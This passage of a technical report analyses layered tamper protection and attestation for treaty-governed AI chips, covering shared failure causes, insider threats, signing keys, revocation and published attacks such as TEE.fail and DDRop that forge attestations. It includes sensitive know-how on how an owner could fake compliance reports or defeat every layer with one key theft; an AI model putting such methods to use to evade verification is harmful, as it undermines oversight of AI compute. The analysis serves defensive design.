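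But the taps and the sensors would both sit in the owner's hall, need tamper-evident enclosures, and send their readings to secured computers for analysis. If they shared an enclosure design, one flaw in it would undermine both. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on enough people knowing about a violation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator could involve only a small, well-vetted and closely watched group, which would weaken all of these at once. They count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and expect automation to reduce such numbers. The six layers look more like three when grouped by what could defeat them: the chips, the devices around them, and the people. Baker and colleagues expect an owner to be able to get around the chip features and the external devices until much more research is done, so an early treaty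 would depend mainly on people.

### What the layers share

The designer and the supplier are the most obvious shared weaknesses. NVIDIA supplies the GPUs, the CPUs and the switches in its 72-GPU cabinet, so a mistake in its security software or its signing process could affect the package, the server and the rack together. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers typically can't fix hardware flaws in finished chips, and estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

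Layers that have no parts in common can still fail together if the same people work on them. One contractor may install the server's mesh, service the hall's cameras and repair the racks. Splitting a task between two people helps only if the attacker needs a different method for each. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of security failures written for nuclear managers, Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves kidnapped two managers' families and stole £26 million.

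Power and network connections are easier to overlook because they seem to be part of the building. If one circuit feeds the alarms at all three boundaries, one switch can silence them all unless they have batteries. If every alarm reaches the verifier through the same cable, cutting it hides what happens at all three boundaries. Similarly, anyone who obtains a master key can get through every layer it opens.

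Reliance on secret designs is another shared weakness. If each layer is strong partly because the attacker doesn't know where the sensors are, one stolen archive, or one engineer who worked on the whole system, weakens every layer. Publishing the designs would let outsiders find flaws, but it would also help an owner who wants to evade the protections. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for scrutiny and withholding others. In that case, the people who hold the withheld details for the server and the hall should not know those for the package.

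One team may be able to defeat two layers even if they were made by different companies and have different staff and power supplies. The microscope and specialists that help an attacker understand an enclosure's sensors can also help them attack the chip's package. Most diagrams of a defence leave out the attacker's laboratory because it isn't part of the defence. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the methods chipmakers use to diagnose faulty chips also help people who want to alter working ones.

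### Putting a number on shared failures

Reliability engineers have a simple way to account for shared causes: the *beta factor*, written *β*, which is the share of each component's failures that come from a common cause. *Beta Factor Model*, a page in software maker PTC's manual, explains that the model separates individual failures from common-cause failures and assumes that a common cause defeats every component in the group.

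If an attacker beats each layer with probability *p*, the shared cause occurs with probability *βp*, and each layer fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − *β*)*p*. The chance that all *n* layers fail is then roughly

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]ⁿ

PTC's version drops the second term because several separate failures rarely happen at once. The table keeps it and sets *p* to 0.1 for illustration.

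| Number of layers | No shared failures | 5% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0140 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0059 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.0101 |

If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, the chance of losing all three layers is about 0.011, nearly 11 times the figure for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer reduces the chance of losing every layer by only 6%, because the shared cause defeats that layer too. Halving the shared fraction reduces it by 45%. With three layers, shared causes account for half the risk even when they make up only 1% of each layer's failures, so a designer who wants to multiply the three probabilities has to rule out almost every shared cause.

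The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer. A bribed guard might open the hall and the rack but not the package. Nuclear risk analysts mostly use extended versions, with separate parameters for causes that defeat two, three or more components, and they estimate these from plant records. Nobody has comparable records of break-ins at sealed AI chips, so any value of *β* for them is a judgement. The method also suits sets of similar parts, such as backup pumps, better than layers as different as a door, a mesh and a chip package. It is still useful for deciding whether to spend money on another layer or on removing something the existing ones share.

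### An attacker of unknown strength

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because the same attacker faces all of them and the defender doesn't know how good that attacker is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance of a weak attacker, who beats each layer with probability 0.02, and a 10% chance of a strong one, who beats each with probability 0.8. Against either attacker, the layers fail independently.

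If 90% of attackers have a 2% chance of beating each of three layers and the other 10% have an 80% chance, the risk should be calculated for each group before averaging. The chance that an attacker beats all three layers is then 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.8³, or about 0.051. Averaging first gives a 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098 chance of beating one layer, and multiplying three of these averages gives about 0.0009, which understates the risk by a factor of more than 50.

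Nearly all of the joint failure probability comes from the strong attacker, so protection that hinders only weak attackers adds almost nothing here. If the weak attacker's chance of defeating each layer fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the joint probability would hardly change. If the strong attacker's chance fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the joint probability would drop by a third, to 0.034. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality instead would bring it to 0.041. Once one layer has failed, the attacker is probably the strong one, so the verifier should trust the remaining layers less.

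Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability can describe deliberate attacks, even one that happens only once, because the defender doesn't know who will attack, when, or with what skill. Some security specialists reject this use of probability because attackers act on purpose. Littlewood and Strigini concede that past data are almost no help in predicting one-off attacks by hostile governments. The 90% and 10% would therefore have to come from intelligence judgements, and two analysts might disagree widely. But whatever the mix of attackers, averaging each layer's chance of failure across them and then multiplying the averages understates the chance that all the layers fail together, as long as some attackers are better than others at every layer.

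### What a shared laboratory saves

These probabilities leave out how many chips the attacker needs. A designer can include that number by applying the cost formula *F* + *n* × *c* to each layer separately. The figures below are invented and assume four chips per server.

| Layer | Fixed cost | Cost per enclosure | Total for 1 chip | Total for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | $2 million | None | $2 million | $2 million |
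| Server | $20 million | $10,000 | $20.01 million | $45 million |
| Package | $50 million | $50,000 | $50.05 million | $550 million |
| All three | | | $72.06 million | $597 million |

Only the server and package costs grow with the number of chips. Suppose the fixed costs for the server and the package each include $15 million for a laboratory and its staff, and one laboratory can do both jobs. The attacker then saves $15 million, which is 21% of the cost of reaching one chip but only 2.5% of the cost of reaching 10,000. Adding up the layers' separate costs therefore overstates the protection against a thief who wants one secret, but barely changes the estimate for an owner who wants to free thousands of chips.

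The owner gains much more if the laboratory can industrialise the work. Cutting both costs per enclosure by 90% would reduce the cost of the 10,000-chip attack from $582 million to about $110 million, before the cost of developing the process. An attack that works without opening anything could reduce the cost further, because it might need only software. Petrie and Aarne therefore require security against non-invasive attacks, which they call scalable, but only resistance to invasive ones.

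O'Gara and colleagues propose varying the design of AI chips, so that a method that defeats one design opens only a fraction of the chips. If there are four package designs and each takes $50 million of research to defeat, attacking 10,000 chips could cost $150 million more than if they all shared one design. But if every chip holds the same secret, variety helps the attacker, who can choose the weakest design. O'Gara and colleagues also expect that replacing AI chips about every three years will interrupt attackers, if each generation fixes the flaws of the last. Attackers would then have to pay the fixed cost again, although old chips remain worth attacking for as long as they are useful.

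### Evidence from separately written software

The best evidence on whether separately made defences fail separately comes from software. Duplicating hardware works well against wear, because two pumps seldom wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the same doesn't immediately follow for programs, which fail because of design mistakes. Engineers hoped to solve this with N-version programming, which involves having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority answer.

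In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

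Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 such tests. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

Careful people make mistakes like these independently. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and a second version fail 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. A shared teacher or classroom doesn't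 explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their studies. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Littlewood and Strigini, systems of several versions in such experiments were still much more reliable on average than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

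The researchers Eckhardt and Lee produced a mathematical model, which Littlewood and Strigini summarise, that explains why separate teams don't produce independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*, and let *Q* be the average of *θ* over all inputs. Two teams that never communicate will produce programs that fail together with probability

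*Q*² + Var(*θ*)

The variance, Var(*θ*), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard, so joint failures are at least as common as under independence, and usually more common. The example of weak and strong attackers follows the same pattern. For two layers, *Q*² is 0.0096 and the variance is 0.0548, almost six times as large.

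Tamper protection may well suffer from the same problem. The engineers who design a package, a server mesh and a hall alarm may have read the same standards and trained at the same few firms, so they could all overlook the same attack. This is an analogy, since nobody has run the equivalent experiment with enclosures, and running one would be very expensive. To be 95% confident that an attacker beats all three layers less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 realistic attacks in a row without a success. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that informal arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

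Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment again with the old method of writing many versions of the same program, now that language models have made them much cheaper to write. A designer could use this method to produce separate monitoring software for the package, the server and the hall. But if the same model writes all of it from the same specification, the layers have one designer, and having several versions is little evidence that they are independent.

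### When extra people add risk

Adding a layer usually means adding people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that hiring more guards to protect nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make them less secure. An extra guard may be an insider who helps the attackers. Guards may also relax because they expect a colleague to deal with the problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. In an AI data hall, the guard at the door might ignore an odd visit because the rack has its own alarm, while the owner's staff might skip checks on the rack because the chip package is supposed to be secure.

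Guards are a realistic insider threat. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. In another database they cite, conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the cases. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

The risk from adding staff depends heavily on which layers each worker can open. Suppose each of three layers has ten workers, and each worker independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance of at least one corrupt worker is 9.6% in a single layer and 26% among all thirty. If any worker can open every layer, going from one layer to three nearly triples the risk. If each worker can open only their own layer, the attacker needs a corrupt worker in all three, and the chance of that is about 0.09%, roughly 300 times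 lower than when any worker can open everything.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation. As managers hired more guards, security rose, then fell before reaching the target, because hiring exceeded the managers' capacity to supervise and the number of infiltrators grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse. Overconfidence alone didn't make security fall, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. The backfire depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that the capacity for supervision stays constant as the guard force grows, whereas a well-run site would expand both.

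The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn made a similar criticism of Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He examined an example in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force no longer collapses, and at 0.95 it quickly approaches complete effectiveness. No public data showed which version was right. Larger forces can also make sure that nobody works alone on a critical task, and one traitor does less harm among 20 guards than among five. Bunn recommends measuring the effect of adding guards in mock attacks.

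Bunn's argument about guard numbers is stronger than Sagan's, since Sagan's steepest decline comes from the arithmetic he chose. But Bunn's examples of safety in numbers come from gun battles, where 19 loyal guards can outfight one traitor. One traitor with the right access may be enough to compromise sealed chips, so protecting them depends more on limiting what each person can open than on the number of guards.

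### Making the layers fail differently

Designers can make layers less likely to fail together, and Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to do it. *Separation* means keeping the layers away from common causes of failure, for example with different staff and power supplies. *Forced diversity* means requiring different methods, so that an influence designers can't remove affects each layer differently. *Tailored diversity* means choosing each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

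A model by Littlewood and Miller shows why different methods can help. Where two layers A and B have different weaknesses, the chance that both fail is

*Q*ᴀ*Q*ʙ + Cov(*θ*ᴀ, *θ*ʙ)

Here *Q*ᴀ and *Q*ʙ are the layers' average failure rates, and the covariance, Cov, measures whether attacks that beat A also tend to beat B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two layers with complementary weaknesses can do better than independent ones. Littlewood and Strigini report that researchers have achieved this in an experiment with different methods of finding software faults, though not with whole programs.

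In a hypothetical case, half of all attacks come from insiders and half from outsiders with specialist tools. A guarded door stops most outsiders but not the owner's technicians. Behind the door, the designer can add either a rack lock controlled by the same staff or a sealed server whose alarm goes straight to the verifier.

| | Beaten by insiders | Beaten by outsiders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
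| Guarded door | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Rack lock | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sealed server | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Door and rack lock together | 0.0361 | 0.0001 | 0.0181 |
| Door and sealed server together | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |

All three layers look equally good on average, and two independent layers would fail together with probability 0.01. The door and the rack lock fail together more often than that because they share a weakness, while the door and the sealed server do so less often. The gap grows if the attacker knows which layers are in place. Against the door and the rack lock, such an attacker will recruit an insider and succeed with probability 0.0361. That is 19 times the probability of success against the door and the sealed server, where both approaches are equally likely to work.

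These joint figures assume that the two layers fail independently within each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that holds without this assumption, because two layers cannot both fail more often than the stronger one fails alone. For the door and the sealed server, the limit is 0.01 against either kind of attacker. For the door and the rack lock, it is 0.19 against insiders, which is no better than the door by itself. A cautious verifier can use this limit when there is no evidence that the layers fail independently.

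Baker and colleagues' personnel measures may complement other checks in this way. A state that wants to defeat the chips' security features needs people to find flaws, tamper with hardware or slip an altered design into a factory, any of whom could become a whistleblower. Hiding a data centre underwater to avoid satellites would mean hiring one of the few companies that know how to build one. Because evading one check exposes the violator to another, the checks are less likely to all fail than you would expect from their separate failure rates. This advantage shrinks as evasion requires fewer people.

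Diversity has drawbacks. Every additional design needs its own experts, spare parts and security review, and a second supplier may make a worse product than the first. Diversity also conflicts with mutual trust. O'Gara and colleagues want variety among chips, while Baker and colleagues want the monitoring devices to be as simple as possible and the same for all parties, so that each country can examine them closely. One way to satisfy both is to use the same design in every country for a given layer, but different designs for the package, the server and the hall. A flaw in the server design would then affect every country, but the package and hall layers would still protect the hardware. The package would, however, remain exposed to a class break.

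### A checklist for finding shared causes

1. Make a grid with the layers across the top and, down the side, everything a layer needs: designer, factory, installer, repair staff, software, signing keys, power, network route and the people who answer its alarms. Fill it with the names of actual companies, people and circuits. A name that appears twice in a row marks a shared cause.
2. Trace each name back at least one step. Two suppliers may buy the same security chip or use the same software library, and two guard companies may have the same owner.
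3. Assume that each name in turn stops working, and then that it works for the attacker. Write down which layers fall in each case. A bribed repair company can do things that a bankrupt one can't.
4. Give an imaginary attacker all the design documents and see which layers still hold.
5. List the equipment and skills needed to beat each layer, and count anything the attacker can reuse only once. Do this separately for one chip and for 10,000.
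6. Estimate each layer's chance of failure for each type of attacker before combining the layers. Use the stronger layer's figure alone wherever nobody can show that the two fail independently.
7. Before paying for another layer, compare it with the cost of removing the largest shared cause in the grid.
8. Fill in the grid again whenever a supplier, a repair contract or a software version changes, because a replacement part can connect layers that were separate when the hall opened.

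## Divide the keys so that one theft does not open every layer

Layers with different suppliers, staff and power supplies can still fail together if one key signs all the reports they send to the verifier. A thief who copies that key can report that every boundary is intact while opening all of them. A nested system needs at least six kinds of key.

| Key | Where it is kept | What its signature should show | What a thief could do |
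|---|---|---|---|
| GPU identity key | Inside the package | The GPU is genuine and runs the stated firmware | Impersonate that GPU |
| Host attestation key | In the server's main processor | The server runs the stated software | Lie about the software, and about anything the server passes on |
| Enclosure key | In the enclosure's controller | The enclosure is closed | Report an open enclosure as closed |
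| Firmware signing key | With the manufacturer | Devices may run this code | Replace the code that performs the other checks |
| Licence key | With the authoriser | The chip may compute | Unlock every chip that accepts the key |
| Registry key | With whoever keeps the hall's list of machines | This machine belongs in this hall | Add machines that nobody has inspected |

GPU, host and enclosure keys differ from machine to machine, so a thief has to steal them one at a time, but firmware, licence and registry keys usually cover thousands of machines.

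### How one attestation comes to depend on several keys

An NVIDIA GPU cannot attest to a whole server by itself. In its confidential computing mode, it encrypts its traffic with the host (the server's main processor) and signs reports about its own state. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software across many servers, explains that the GPU needs a host with matching protections and that the host is the "trust anchor" for attestation. The protected software runs on the host in a *confidential virtual machine*, an encrypted environment that the server's own operating system can't read. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

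*EnclaveX* (2026), *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) each describe parts of the process. With an Intel host, it can run as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The GPU adds the number to a report on its firmware and settings, and signs the report with its attestation key. NVIDIA's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine GPU.
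3. Software in the confidential virtual machine puts the GPU's report into a data field of the host's own report.
4. The host signs the combined report with its attestation key. A second key, unique to that processor, certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the second key.
5. The verifier checks both sets of signatures and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.
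6. The GPU releases the session keys that protect the work only after these checks succeed.

The result depends on at least five keys: the GPU's key, the host's two keys, and the certificate keys of NVIDIA and Intel. These keys do different jobs, so they don't provide redundancy. Only the host's signature ties this GPU to this server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the GPU's signature also doesn't show where the machine is.

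### What TEE.fail showed

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the host that was disclosed in October 2025. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers observed traffic between a server's processor and its encrypted memory and recovered the key that certifies the processor's attestations. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The server was fully up to date, and Intel's status check still rated it as trustworthy. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign valid reports for unprotected software.

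They then took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two AI-related applications accepted it while the work ran unprotected. The applications relied on the host to report which GPU it was using, so the researchers didn't have to open a GPU or steal a key from one. A theft at the server therefore defeated the assurance about the package.

An owner of governed chips could use the same weakness to run forbidden work on one set of GPUs while a compliant machine elsewhere supplied the reports.

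Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network in which every validating computer held the same master key. They extracted this key from one computer without needing the processor's certification key. Because all the computers shared the master key, this defeated the confidentiality of the whole network, regardless of how many computers it had.

The processor makers do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of server processors that the research covers and says that Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an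 update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that secure enclaves separate the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. The vendors leave it to whoever runs the chip to keep intruders away, which is a defensible position for companies that sell to cloud providers. But a governed chip is run by its owner, so its signature can be trusted only if nobody has tampered with the server. To be sure of that, the verifier has to control at least one boundary.

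Two attacks published in September 2026 make the condition harder to meet. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device with $159 worth of parts to make an Intel processor sign a false record of the software it had loaded. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the device. Intel's stronger memory protection setting doesn't prevent the forgery. Previous active attacks of this kind worked only on an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The other attack, *Mior* (2026), forges valid reports on AMD processors using software alone, so even perfect physical security wouldn't stop it.

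The attacker does not have to copy a key in either case, because the processor uses its own key to sign a false statement. A designer should therefore ask whether someone could copy each signer's key and whether someone could feed the signer false information. From here on, "theft" covers both.

These attacks target Intel and AMD host processors. NVIDIA's GB200 cabinet uses its own Grace processors instead, which removes one known weakness but puts both the GPU's and the host's certificates under NVIDIA.

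### Tying a machine to a building

Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure place and accepting only listed processors. Both defences address a gap that better software alone seems unable to close. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation to the network connection that delivers it. None stopped an attacker from showing the verifier a legitimate server and diverting the data to another machine.

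Some systems use a machine's network address as evidence of its location. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* requires each virtual machine to keep attesting from the same address, which makes it harder to copy the virtual machine elsewhere. The address is weak evidence of location when the owner runs the network and can forward traffic from that address to another building.

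Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a stronger method called Data Center Execution Assurance. It adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip in the server that has its own keys. The cloud provider certifies each TPM as part of its data centre. The protocol has four steps:

1. As the server starts, it records digests of its firmware, operating system and virtual-machine software in the physical TPM.
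2. A software TPM, which serves the virtual machine, creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a digest of that key into its Intel attestation. The physical TPM signs the same digest.
4. The verifier checks that both attestations are fresh, that they refer to the same key, and that their records of the software agree.

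An attacker might run the virtual machine at home and borrow TPM evidence from a cloud server. The verifier would reject that evidence because its key differs from the one in the Intel attestation. The verifier couldn't detect the substitution from software records alone, because two servers with identical software produce identical records, but the provider's certificate identifies the physical machine.

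An hourly check would take negligible time. Rezabek and colleagues timed each operation 500 times and found that a software TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its evidence, an Intel attestation on Google's cloud took 0.05 seconds, and the comparison took 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and Intel attestation on a local server took 1.1 seconds, so a setup using both might need almost two seconds.

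The protocol's assumptions matter more than the delay. Rezabek and colleagues prove that it resists an attacker who controls all the host's software, but they assume that the server arrived uncompromised, that nobody tampers with it, and that attackers can't forge hardware signatures. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker with a key stolen by TEE.fail's method. Rezabek and colleagues also trust the cloud provider to guard the building, because it would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. That reasoning is plausible for a cloud company with thousands of customers, but it fails when the owner is the suspect, because the same party would guard the building, certify the TPMs and benefit from lying.

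Rezabek and colleagues suggest an extension that suits governed chips better. An independent authority, which could be the verifier, could certify machines on the owner's premises, relying on tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records instead of the cloud provider's reputation. They haven't built this version, and their prototype covers the Intel host but not the GPUs attached to it.

### A registry of approved processors

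Intel moved towards approved lists in 2026. Its draft technical standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Owners, cloud companies or fleet managers sign these statements, not Intel, so the verifier relies on two separate sets of certificates, one for the processor and one for its owner. Intel has published software to create and check the statements.

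For governed chips, the verifier or someone it trusts should sign the statement, since an owner's claims about its own machines prove little. The statement names an owner but not a location, so an inspector would still have to see the machine in the hall before signing. The draft lets each verifier decide which signers to trust.

Such a registry would make TEE.fail less useful to an attacker. The verifier would reject a key stolen from a processor bought on the open market because that processor isn't on the list. The attacker would have to open a listed server, inside the boundaries the verifier watches, and could use the stolen key to impersonate only that server. Rezabek and colleagues also propose a public log of attestation keys, where a duplicate would reveal a cloned machine.

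The owner can still try to take a machine off the list by resetting it. In Intel's system, a factory reset gives a machine a new identity, and every earlier statement about it stops matching. This is useful when a server is sold honestly, but a cheating owner could reset a server and claim that the machine with the old identity was scrapped, so a vanished identity is as suspect as a missing chip.

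### Keys made from the enclosure itself

Some tamper-responsive enclosures don't need the usual battery because their own physical properties produce the key. For example, a mesh wrapped around a circuit board has tiny electrical variations that the factory can't control or reproduce. Engineers call this a *physical unclonable function*.

Each time the power comes on, a controller measures the mesh, corrects small errors in the measurements and computes the key from them. The key doesn't exist while the power is off, so there is nothing to erase. If somebody drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the controller can no longer compute the key. The enclosure can therefore protect a server in transit or during a power cut.

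But the measurements also change with temperature, humidity and age, so designers have to choose how many errors the controller will correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that the mesh yields 1,000 bits, of which up to 8% change under normal conditions, and the controller can correct errors in up to 12%. If drilling a small hole changes another 2%, the total is at most 10% and the controller still recovers the key. Reducing the limit to 9% would catch the hole on a hot day, when normal variation reaches 8%, but not on a cool one, when it might be only 3%. It would also leave very little margin before a healthy server lost its key.

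The method also protects the key less well once the server is running, because the key is then in working memory and the enclosure needs active sensors to protect it. Opening the enclosure for repairs may change it permanently, in which case the verifier has to register a new key. Engineers have built such enclosures around small cryptographic modules, but a server's cooling pipes, network cables and large temperature swings make consistent measurement much harder.

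The number of thefts an attacker needs depends on how the rest of the system uses the enclosure's key. The system can combine it with the GPU's secret to produce a single signing key. Opening the enclosure then stops the GPU from signing anything, but an attacker who copies the combined key from the running GPU defeats both layers with one theft. Alternatively, the enclosure's controller and the GPU can sign separately, and the verifier checks both signatures. A designer can also use both approaches by making the GPU need the enclosure's key to start and requiring a separate signature from the enclosure.

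### Several signatures for one decision

Registries and enclosures protect the keys of individual machines, but keys that cover thousands of machines need to be protected by requiring several organisations to agree. Petrie and Aarne want a device to accept new rules only when enough members of a fixed group of stakeholders have approved them. They would allow different groups for different kinds of update.

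Requiring more signatures makes it harder for an attacker to steal enough keys, but it also makes a legitimate request more likely to fail. The table below uses invented figures and assumes the signers are independent. Each signer has a 5% chance of losing its key to the attacker and, separately, a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a legitimate request.

| Signatures required | Chance that the attacker gets enough keys | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
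|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring everyone's signature gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any one signer block an urgent security fix. Requiring three of five signatures protects much better than a single signer against both theft and blocked fixes, but only if the signers don't share weaknesses. If a tenth of each signer's theft risk came from a cause that affected all five, such as a flaw in the same model of key-storage device, the attacker's chance of stealing enough keys under the three-of-five rule would rise to about 0.6%, five times as high.

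Political alliances also make signers less independent. If three allied governments can approve an update by themselves, a rival will see them as effectively one signer. A treaty could require at least one signature from each bloc, but this would give each bloc a veto over updates.

Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change the rules for accepting later updates. This flexibility is useful over a long treaty, but an attacker who obtains enough signatures once could reduce the requirement to one signature and never need the others again. Changing these rules should therefore require more signatures than an ordinary update.

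The power to disable chips also needs to be divided, because anyone who holds the key could sabotage a rival's data centre, even if every chip there complies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Each device should check each signer's signature separately, or the signers should use a method that never assembles the full key in one place. If five agencies hold pieces of a key but reassemble it on one computer whenever they sign something, an attacker only has to compromise that computer. Firmware, licences and the registry should also have different signers, because if the same three officials approve all three, one group still controls them all.

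### How revocation works

Revoking a key usually means that the verifier stops accepting it. The verifier, or the authority that issued the key's certificate, adds the certificate to a published list, and anyone who checks the list then rejects signatures made with that key. Revocation doesn't change the chip itself, so an owner who doesn't care about passing the next check can keep using the chip, unless it also needs regular licences and the authoriser stops issuing them.

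Firmware needs its own form of revocation, because an old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. Petrie and Aarne describe *rollback protection*, in which a device keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware. Raising that number revokes every earlier version on the device. The public keys a device uses to check signatures can be harder to replace, because some are built permanently into the silicon. Designers should include spare keys from the start, with a rule for retiring a compromised one.

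An expiry date limits the damage from a theft that nobody notices. Bronk and colleagues provide no built-in way to revoke an individual ownership statement, and advise signers to keep the validity period short. But Intel's tool defaults to five years, longer than the roughly three years after which O'Gara and colleagues expect owners to replace AI chips. If a machine becomes untrustworthy at a random moment in the validity period, a five-year statement stays valid for another two and a half years on average, and a 30-day statement for another 15 days. The shorter period helps only if somebody checks the machine before renewing its statement.

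Signers can also prepare to revoke many machines at once. Bronk and colleagues suggest a separate intermediate certificate for each fleet or batch. Revoking that certificate cancels every statement issued under it. A verifier could issue one per hall, so that a corrupt inspector in one hall wouldn't force the verifier to recertify the others.

Knowing which key to revoke is the hard part. The server in the TEE.fail research still had a good status after the researchers copied its key. Revoking every processor of the same type would also cut off honest owners, who would have no software fix.

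### Finding the smallest set of thefts

A small graph can show how many thefts an attacker needs to open every layer. Each arrow in the graphs below means that whoever controls the item on the left can fake the item on the right. The attacker wants to convince the verifier that the package, server and hall are all intact when none of them is.

In the simplest design, the host collects the GPU's report, the enclosure's status and the machine's location, and signs them together:

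```
            +--> package report
            |
host key ---+--> enclosure status
            |
            +--> location in the hall
```

An attacker who steals only the host key can use a genuine report from another GPU, as TEE.fail demonstrated, and write the other two entries.

The obvious improvement is for each layer to sign for itself. The GPU signs for the package, and the enclosure's controller signs for the server. A device that the verifier installs in the hall confirms which machines are there. The verifier's registry lists the public key of every device and which GPUs belong in which enclosure, so the owner can't substitute a report from elsewhere. An attacker now seems to need three keys. But adding the keys that control the devices changes the answer:

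```
firmware key ---+--> GPU key ---------> package
                |
                +--> enclosure key ---> server
                |
registry key ---+--> hall key --------> hall
```

We can find the smallest set of thefts that defeats every layer by following the arrows backwards from each one and listing every key along the way. All three lists contain the firmware and registry keys. The package's list also contains the GPU key, the server's contains the enclosure key, and the hall's contains the hall key. Any key on all three lists is enough to defeat every layer, so a thief needs only the firmware key or the registry key. If one company signs the firmware for all three devices, a thief with its key can install code that never reports tampering. A thief with the registry key can register their own devices as genuine.

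The next step is to split those two keys among several organisations, with no organisation holding both kinds.

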